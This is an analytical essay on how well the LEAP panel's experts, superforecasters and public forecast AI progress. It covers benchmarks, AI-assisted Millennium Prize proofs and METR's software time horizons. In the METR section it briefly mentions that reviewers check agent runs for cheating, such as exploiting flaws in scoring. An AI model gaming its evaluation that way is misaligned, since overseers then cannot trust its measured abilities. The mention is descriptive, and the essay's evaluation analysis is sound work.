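LEAP also asked how much AI would affect society overall by the end of 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver modeled on the earthquake scale. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level is a much larger impact than the one below. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as the printing press, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

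Respondents divided 100% probability among levels 5 to 10. In mid-2025 the experts gave a 63% chance to level 8 or higher, and the public gave 43%. A person's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. LEAP asked the question again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the institute compared the averages, using only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

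| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far and closed about half of their gap with the experts. The public's gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

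Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their expected level by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some presumably learned something new, while others' answers may just vary from day to day.

### Whether slow updating is a mistake

A forecaster who hardly changes their mind may still be well calibrated. People who already expected fast progress shouldn't raise their forecasts when it happens. They should change their forecasts only when news differs from what they expected, and the size of the change should depend on how informative the news is about the question.

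Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of becoming a technology of the century, then sees a new model that would be twice as likely to exist by now if AI were on that path as if it were not. They should raise their estimate to 33%. But if they think the model would be only slightly more likely on that path, because a clever product is weak evidence about society in 2040, then moving to 21% or 22% is reasonable.

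The recent news seems to have surprised the public, since about half of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll said AI was moving faster than they had expected. If LEAP's members felt the same way, a change of 0.07 looks too small. But they could also believe that AI is improving quickly and that laws, habits and employers will keep its effects modest. The small change is therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration.

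A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. A single increase of 0.39 doesn't show that the superforecasters failed to do this, since they may have reacted correctly to a surprising year. Several more increases in a row would suggest that they were reacting too slowly each time.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift toward earlier dates for human-level AI across surveys of AI researchers. But those surveys sampled different people, so a change in who answered could explain part of the shift. LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to distinguish learning from noise and to see who becomes more accurate after revising their forecasts.

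By this standard, the public's stable forecasts look better than the experts' rising ones. But someone who forecasts 7.2 every year will never show a suspicious trend and may still be badly wrong about 2040.

### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

On one prominent question, the public appeared to expect faster progress than the experts. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures on its own. The public's average answer for this scenario was 26%, and the experts' was 23%.

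As titotal pointed out, these numbers are predicted shares of a panel vote in 2030, not probabilities of rapid progress. Experts with very different views of the future can therefore give the same answer. An answer of 33% could come from an expert who is certain that a third of the panel will choose "rapid", or from one who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the whole panel will choose it and otherwise expects nobody to.

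The institute corrected the wording in both its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, but we can't tell from the correction what respondents thought they were answering. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and many people probably gave their estimate of the chance of rapid progress instead. Misunderstanding is a real problem in such surveys, and Murphy and colleagues dropped another question, about AI in school lessons, because so many respondents had misread it.

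The public's 26% is therefore poor evidence that ordinary people expect faster progress than experts do. But the problem barely affects the overall comparison, because this question accounts for only one of the 68 forecasts.

Later waves used the scenarios better. Respondents assumed that one scenario had come true and predicted what would follow, so they didn't have to guess how a panel would vote. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public expected the speed of progress to make less difference. The answers still depend on how each respondent imagines "rapid" progress.

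### Early results

The clearest early miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey wave that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 result will be at least 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

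The test is very small, though. A reader who commented on the institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than any of them, but it solved only two problems that no AI model had solved before.

Luck may also have raised the top score. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five of 15 about one time in 20. The forecast was for the best score by any model, and companies release many models in a year, so at least one was fairly likely to score well by luck. A careful forecaster would have allowed for that. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low either way, but the size of the miss is weaker evidence of AI's ability than it first appears.

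LEAP participants also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the test of predicting real events. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July 2026 several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, though the Forecasting Research Institute says the overall results are more consistent with a tie than a win. AI may not have beaten the superforecasters yet, but the public's date looks several years too late, and the experts' date probably does too.

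Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

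Some superforecasters expected AI to win on ForecastBench early but doubted that a win would mean much. They argued that many of its questions are about weather, sports or finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. They also argued that with enough attempts, some AI system would eventually win by chance.

Other forecasts have also turned out low. The median expert expected the best score on the FrontierMath test to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%, but GPT-6 Astra has already scored 98% on the test's hardest tier. All three groups' median forecasts for software time horizons at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but one model had passed three hours before the survey closed.

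These early results make forecasters look more pessimistic than a complete record might. A high score can show years early that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but no result can show that it was too high until 2030. Questions about drug sales or the use of AI in science also take longer to settle than questions about benchmark scores. If AI spreads more slowly than it improves, the public's lower forecasts could do better on those questions than they have on benchmarks.

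## Mathematics

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help someone solve one, a milestone much harder than any benchmark. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics and offered $1 million for each. By the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002. The other six included the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and P versus NP, about the limits of fast computation.

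### The 2025 forecasts

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers for all three dates. The experts disagreed widely among themselves. For 2030, a quarter said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

Many doubters thought that these problems need new concepts, and that AI could only apply old ones. One specialist wrote that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". The specialist thought it could get new results from known techniques, but only ones that a top mathematician would find very easy. Others pointed out that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Models at the time solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of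 FrontierMath.

Optimists argued that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked, and they expected the rapid gains on tests to continue. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems within a year and a half. Doubters mostly ignored or dismissed his statement. One of them preferred the view of the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

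The doubters' other main argument was that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. The table shows what this record implies if solutions arrive at random, on average once every 25 years, and AI substantially helps with every one. It also includes forecasts by Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

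| By the end of | One solution every 25 years | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% | 80% |

The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost exactly matched an extrapolation from the historical record alone. This may be a coincidence, but anyone who expected AI to speed up mathematics had a reason to give a higher forecast.

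One solution is a poor basis for estimating a rate, though. Mayland pointed out that the problems are much older than the prize, about a century on average. If seven problems were each open for a century and one was solved, that rate would imply only about a 4% chance of another solution by 2030. Both rates also reflect human mathematicians working without much help from AI, so neither is a good guide to what happens once AI can do research mathematics.

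### The proofs of 2026

In August 2026, AI still seemed some way from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove it but had made significant progress on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof.

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions.

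Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. He published no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They then ran the proof through several independent checking programs, in case one had a bug. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein records that he separately checked all 175,187 files on university servers and found no errors.

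The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human understands the proof and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The first objection is fair, and matters a great deal to people who study mathematics for its ideas. The second is weak, because mathematicians can't be fully certain of long human proofs either, and few of those have been checked independently this many times.

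There was progress on two other Millennium problems in the fall. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on September 11 that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the theory behind the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it did not properly credit the human work it builds on. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

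Less famous problems were also resolved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, the user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. djbinder also tested the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

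The specialist who expected AI to manage only what top mathematicians would find very easy was wrong, since nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. It is harder to say whether AI was creative. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude may therefore have combined known ideas on a scale no person could. Alpöge also guided the work for months, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

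Whether AI was creative hardly matters for judging the forecasts. Either AI was creative enough, with an expert's help, or the problem needed less creativity than people thought. Either way, anyone who gave a low probability because they thought AI lacked creativity was misled.

### Whether the forecast has resolved

LEAP's question has not resolved, and the answer for 2027 will probably be "no". Murphy and colleagues set two conditions for a "yes". First, the Clay Institute must credibly report by the deadline that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped them substantially. Then most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field must agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

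The panel would probably vote "yes". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He works for the company that makes Claude, so the panel may want evidence beyond his own account. It would also have to judge the originality of an argument that specialists have only begun to study.

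The first condition is the bigger obstacle. Mayland assumed that the Clay Institute would report a solution only under its own prize rules, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. No proof from late 2026 can meet those rules before late 2028. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but it also says that reaching rigorous human understanding will be arduous and defends the slow pace of evaluation. It reads more like a decision to wait than a report that someone has found a solution, though a lenient judge could treat it as such a report.

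Even the 2030 deadline is uncertain. The prize rules would require a proof to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and so far the Riemann proof exists mainly as code. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of AI models, but the draft still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

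Some forecasters could therefore score very well for 2027 even though AI did what the question was about. Mayland gave 2% because of the two-year rule, and he would deserve credit for taking it into account. Most experts don't seem to have applied that rule. It would have required someone to publish a solution within about four months of the survey, and they are unlikely to have given that a 10% chance. Their 10% makes more sense as the chance that AI would help find a proof by the end of 2027, which it did more than a year before that deadline.

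### FrontierMath

The public expected clearly lower AI scores than experts did on FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. A guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. LEAP respondents forecast the best score by the start of 2031 on Tiers 1 to 3, which range from hard undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist. They knew that the record in April 2025 was 19%.

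Murphy and colleagues call the benchmark saturated at a score of 90%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected saturation by the end of 2030. These figures are the shares of people whose middle estimate of the score was at least 90%, so they aren't probabilities of saturation. An expert whose middle estimate was 80% could still have thought saturation quite likely.

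Forecasts for a single year were much more accurate. In a separate survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. People who forecast the next year well can still badly underestimate the next five if they expect progress to slow.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, which LEAP's question excludes. But a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems very likely scores above 90% on the easier ones. If so, the experts' median forecast of 75% was at least 15 points too low, and the public's 50% was at least 40 points too low.

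LEAP's rules call for the official result to be based on the original problems, but the title of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* indicates that at least the hardest tier has changed. If Tiers 1 to 3 have also changed, the institute will have to commission a test on the old set. It can also adjust a score if a model has trained on the problems, which could matter because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it.

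### How much one milestone can prove

The public and the experts had given nearly the same probabilities, so the Riemann proof can't show which group is better calibrated. It does favor the experts who gave a 50% chance by 2030 over those who gave 10%.

If the proof counted for all three deadlines, the median expert's squared errors would be 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. But a single proof would settle all three forecasts, so these errors amount to one surprise. Many of the 32 resolutions on djbinder's list probably share a cause as well.

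The public's agreement with the experts may not reflect any knowledge of mathematics. On the Millennium question, members of the public with worse forecasting records tended to expect faster progress, though Murphy and colleagues found only a weak relationship. People who habitually give every dramatic event a moderate chance would come close to the experts on a yes-or-no question. That habit would help less with a benchmark score, where they have to judge how quickly a number will rise. This could explain why the public was more skeptical than the experts only about FrontierMath, but nobody has tested the explanation.

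People who follow AI closely were also surprised, despite having much more recent information. In June 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the Riemann proof probably wouldn't count because the question requires an AI to work independently. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. The public's low forecasts for mathematics in 2025 were therefore a fairly ordinary mistake.

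Yudkowsky also argues that the methods behind the proof should work for any task with a definitive test, including making better AI. If he is right, skeptics need to revise their doubts about AI most in fields such as programming, where a computer can check much of the work. The mathematical results are a weaker reason to change a forecast about drug sales or nursing, where success takes years to measure or depends on people's judgment.

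No published poll seems to have asked whether Americans have heard of any of these proofs. Quinnipiac asked about the pace of AI in March and YouGov asked about its reasoning in July, both before the main results of the fall. The even split over whether AI reasons better than people may have changed since, but only among people who have heard the news and believe it.

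## Long software tasks

Computers can also check much of the work in programming, which has the best-known record of AI progress. METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to do it. In spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast how fast these horizons would grow. The public, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecast for the end of the year, but their median dates for a harder milestone were up to nine years apart.

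### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task.
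2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

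The curve is a logistic function:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is larger when success falls more steeply with task length. Suppose a model gets these results.

| Time a human needs | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's success rate | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Each time task length quadruples, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) fall by a factor of four, from 16 to 4 to 1 to 1/4. A curve with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1 therefore fits these results. The model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

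In real results, the gap between the two horizons can be wider. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

### What a ten-hour horizon means

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, and a model with that horizon can't necessarily work unattended for that long. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model might finish in two or three hours. At the 50% horizon, it also fails about half the time.

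Having a model retry a task it failed doesn't always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The human testers are new to the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code might do a "ten-hour" task much faster. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Researchers disagree about how much a time horizon reveals about ordinary work.

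To count as long, a task must also be hard to split up. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The trend since 2019

The table shows 50% horizons for some leading models of their time. GPT-2's figure is from *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, an engineer's account of the original study. The next five are from METR, which revised its task set in early 2026, and the last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

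| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
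| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, or about once every six months. Recent growth has been faster. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the revised tasks, the estimated doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold.

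METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, and models remain weaker on the latter. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which works out to tenfold growth a year.

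A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed that easy stretch after GPT-4, so some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may be an artifact of the scale. But the scale can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve, which all came after that stretch.

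### How uncertain the figures are

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times are all too high or all too low by as much as individual testers typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

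Some of the known errors have opposite effects. METR leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who know the project.

The choice of tasks also matters. When METR revised its tasks early in the year, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3.6 hours, and its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell 35%, although neither model had changed.

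The longest horizons are the least certain, because there were few tasks that the best models couldn't do. The revised set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million.

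By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it judged progress to be roughly on trend. The November update has longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the times given for how long they take humans are also estimates.

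The shape of the curve is another source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by as much as 35% and raise the 80% horizon by as much as 100%.

These two horizons have moved further apart. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. By April 2026, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours was eight times the best 80% horizon of any model. Some of the gap may come from the curve, but a gap is also to be expected if models sometimes manage very long tasks and still fail at some short ones. That spring, people would have put AI at an hour and a half of work if they judged it by what it does dependably, or at one and a half working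 days if they judged it by what it can sometimes do.

### The forecasts of spring 2026

LEAP asked about 80% horizons between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the longest so far was 1.5 hours. One question asked for the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. Another asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts.

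| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In less than three weeks, AI had passed the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

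AI's time horizon has probably passed eight hours since then. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months after the Mythos result, it reached about 11 hours by late November. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a much higher figure of 26.7 hours for the start of September, extrapolated from an index of other benchmarks. Naam argues that such numbers vastly exceed what AI can do in real work.

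The work-week figure in Faisal's article supports a more cautious answer, because Faisal doesn't say what success rate it assumes. If the rate is 80%, AI is far beyond eight hours. If it is 50%, METR's usual headline measure, then at April's ratio of eight to one a 40-hour week corresponds to an 80% horizon of five hours, or up to ten with a different curve. It is therefore reasonable to think, but not certain, that AI has passed eight hours.

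If AI has already reached this milestone, the median forecast was two years too late among superforecasters, four among experts, and eleven among the public. One early result isn't enough to show that a group was badly calibrated, but the public's forecast of 2037 is hard to defend because it allowed more than ten years to reach the milestone when the task horizon had already doubled in a few weeks.

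### Whether people extrapolate in straight lines

People may predict such late dates because they treat exponential growth as if it were linear. In experiments going back to the 1970s, people who extended a rapidly growing series of numbers by intuition usually guessed far too low. The error starts small and grows with time, which matches LEAP's forecasts, where the three groups nearly agreed about December but not about the next decade.

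The forecasts allow a rough test of this idea. The table uses the gain each group expected between April and December 2026 to project when the horizon would reach eight hours if it kept either doubling at the same rate or gaining the same number of hours each year.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same doubling time | December 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027 |
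| Same number of hours each year | May 2029 | September 2028 | July 2028 |
| Median forecast | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

A straight line fits the superforecasters' forecasts best. Linear thinking can't fully explain the other groups' dates, because even a straight line from the public's own forecast for 2026 reaches eight hours in 2029, eight years before the public's date of 2037. The public expected a gain of 1.5 hours in about eight months, then only about half an hour a year for the next decade. These are medians, so no single person necessarily held both views, but the typical forecast implies that progress would slow sharply.

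METR saw no sign of a slowdown in its data, and found that an exponential curve fit the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Many people may have expected a slowdown, which was a defensible view because companies can't increase their spending on computing power forever.

The form of the questions could also have contributed. LEAP gives respondents background data, and anyone who knows the current value is 1.5 hours is unlikely to stray far from it when forecasting the next eight months. A question that asks for a year offers no such anchor, so someone who has no idea how hard an eight-hour task is for AI may choose a date that just feels distant enough.

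Medians can also make a modest disagreement look large. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance that the trend continues and AI reaches an eight-hour horizon in 2027, and a 55% chance that progress stalls for decades. Their median date is decades away. If they move ten percentage points from the stall to the trend, their median becomes 2027. The nine-year gap between the public and the superforecasters could therefore reflect a fairly small difference in how likely each group thought a stall was. A forecast for December can't vary nearly as much, because even a complete stall would leave the horizon at 1.5 hours.

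The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't explain why the groups diverged. It could separate these explanations by asking the same people what horizon they expect in 2027, 2028 and 2030. People who assume linear growth would add similar amounts each year, while the forecasts of those who expect a stall would level off. It could also ask for the probability that AI reaches an eight-hour horizon by each date, which would make the answers much easier to score.

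### Ajeya Cotra's correction

People who know the trend well can underestimate it too. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted what the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

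Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February. By March 5, Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She didn't take the 12 hours literally because the confidence interval was huge. She found it more persuasive that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and had solved four of them reliably.

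Cotra's January forecast was too low, as the public's expectations were, but her mistake was different. She expected exponential growth but gave too much weight to its older, slower rate. The difference between doubling every seven months and doubling every three and a half is easy to miss over a few weeks, but over a year the slower rate produces about threefold growth and the faster one about elevenfold.

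The March correction may have gone too far. If the work week reported in November is a 50% horizon, it is about 40 hours, at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below 100. A newer model could narrow that gap by the end of December, and the longer tasks in METR's new set make the comparison inexact. Still, on these figures the January forecast was too low but reasonably calibrated, and the March revision, made after one surprising model, was further off.

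Cotra also doubts that the measure will mean much for tasks that take weeks. People can divide most month-long projects into smaller pieces, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a much longer project going by splitting it up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. But if it works even for some kinds of software, forecasts of when AI will reach a horizon of a month or a year could be too late for a reason unrelated to the growth rate.

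Informed forecasters have also been wrong in the other direction. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly compelling arguments for much faster progress that year, perhaps even a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5 had just scored 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in the past but without very large jumps, and six months later Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

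## When the measurements and the experts disagree

The spring 2026 forecasts were about METR's benchmark, and in November a dispute began over how much such benchmarks reveal about real work. Naam compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures on the tasks that AI companies give their own agents. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that widely shared charts badly overstate what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. If so, the public's late dates for long tasks could be closer to the truth about real work, even if they are wrong about benchmarks.

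### Where the two figures come from

The benchmark side of the comparison is an estimate of the time horizon METR would have measured. Analysts start with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. They use models that have both an index score and a METR horizon to work out how the two are related, then convert newer models' index scores into horizons.

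This method gives 26.7 hours for the most capable models as of September 1, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's internal horizon with the benchmark estimate for its own models, which works out to between six and seven hours. These ratios are fairer, because the larger ones partly reflect how far OpenAI and Google trail the leader.

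OpenAI's figure comes from records of the tasks that its research staff give to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains that the company sorted tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, used an AI classifier to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and left out attempts with an uncertain outcome. Naam relies on a November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the November report's success rates for agents working without human intervention. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

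If OpenAI kept its September method, the two kinds of horizon differ in at least four ways.

| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with clear instructions | Whatever researchers chose to delegate |
| Human time | Measured for most tasks, using people new to the project | Estimated |
| Judge of success | Automatic scoring | AI classifier |
| Human help | None available | Available, but an assisted success doesn't count |

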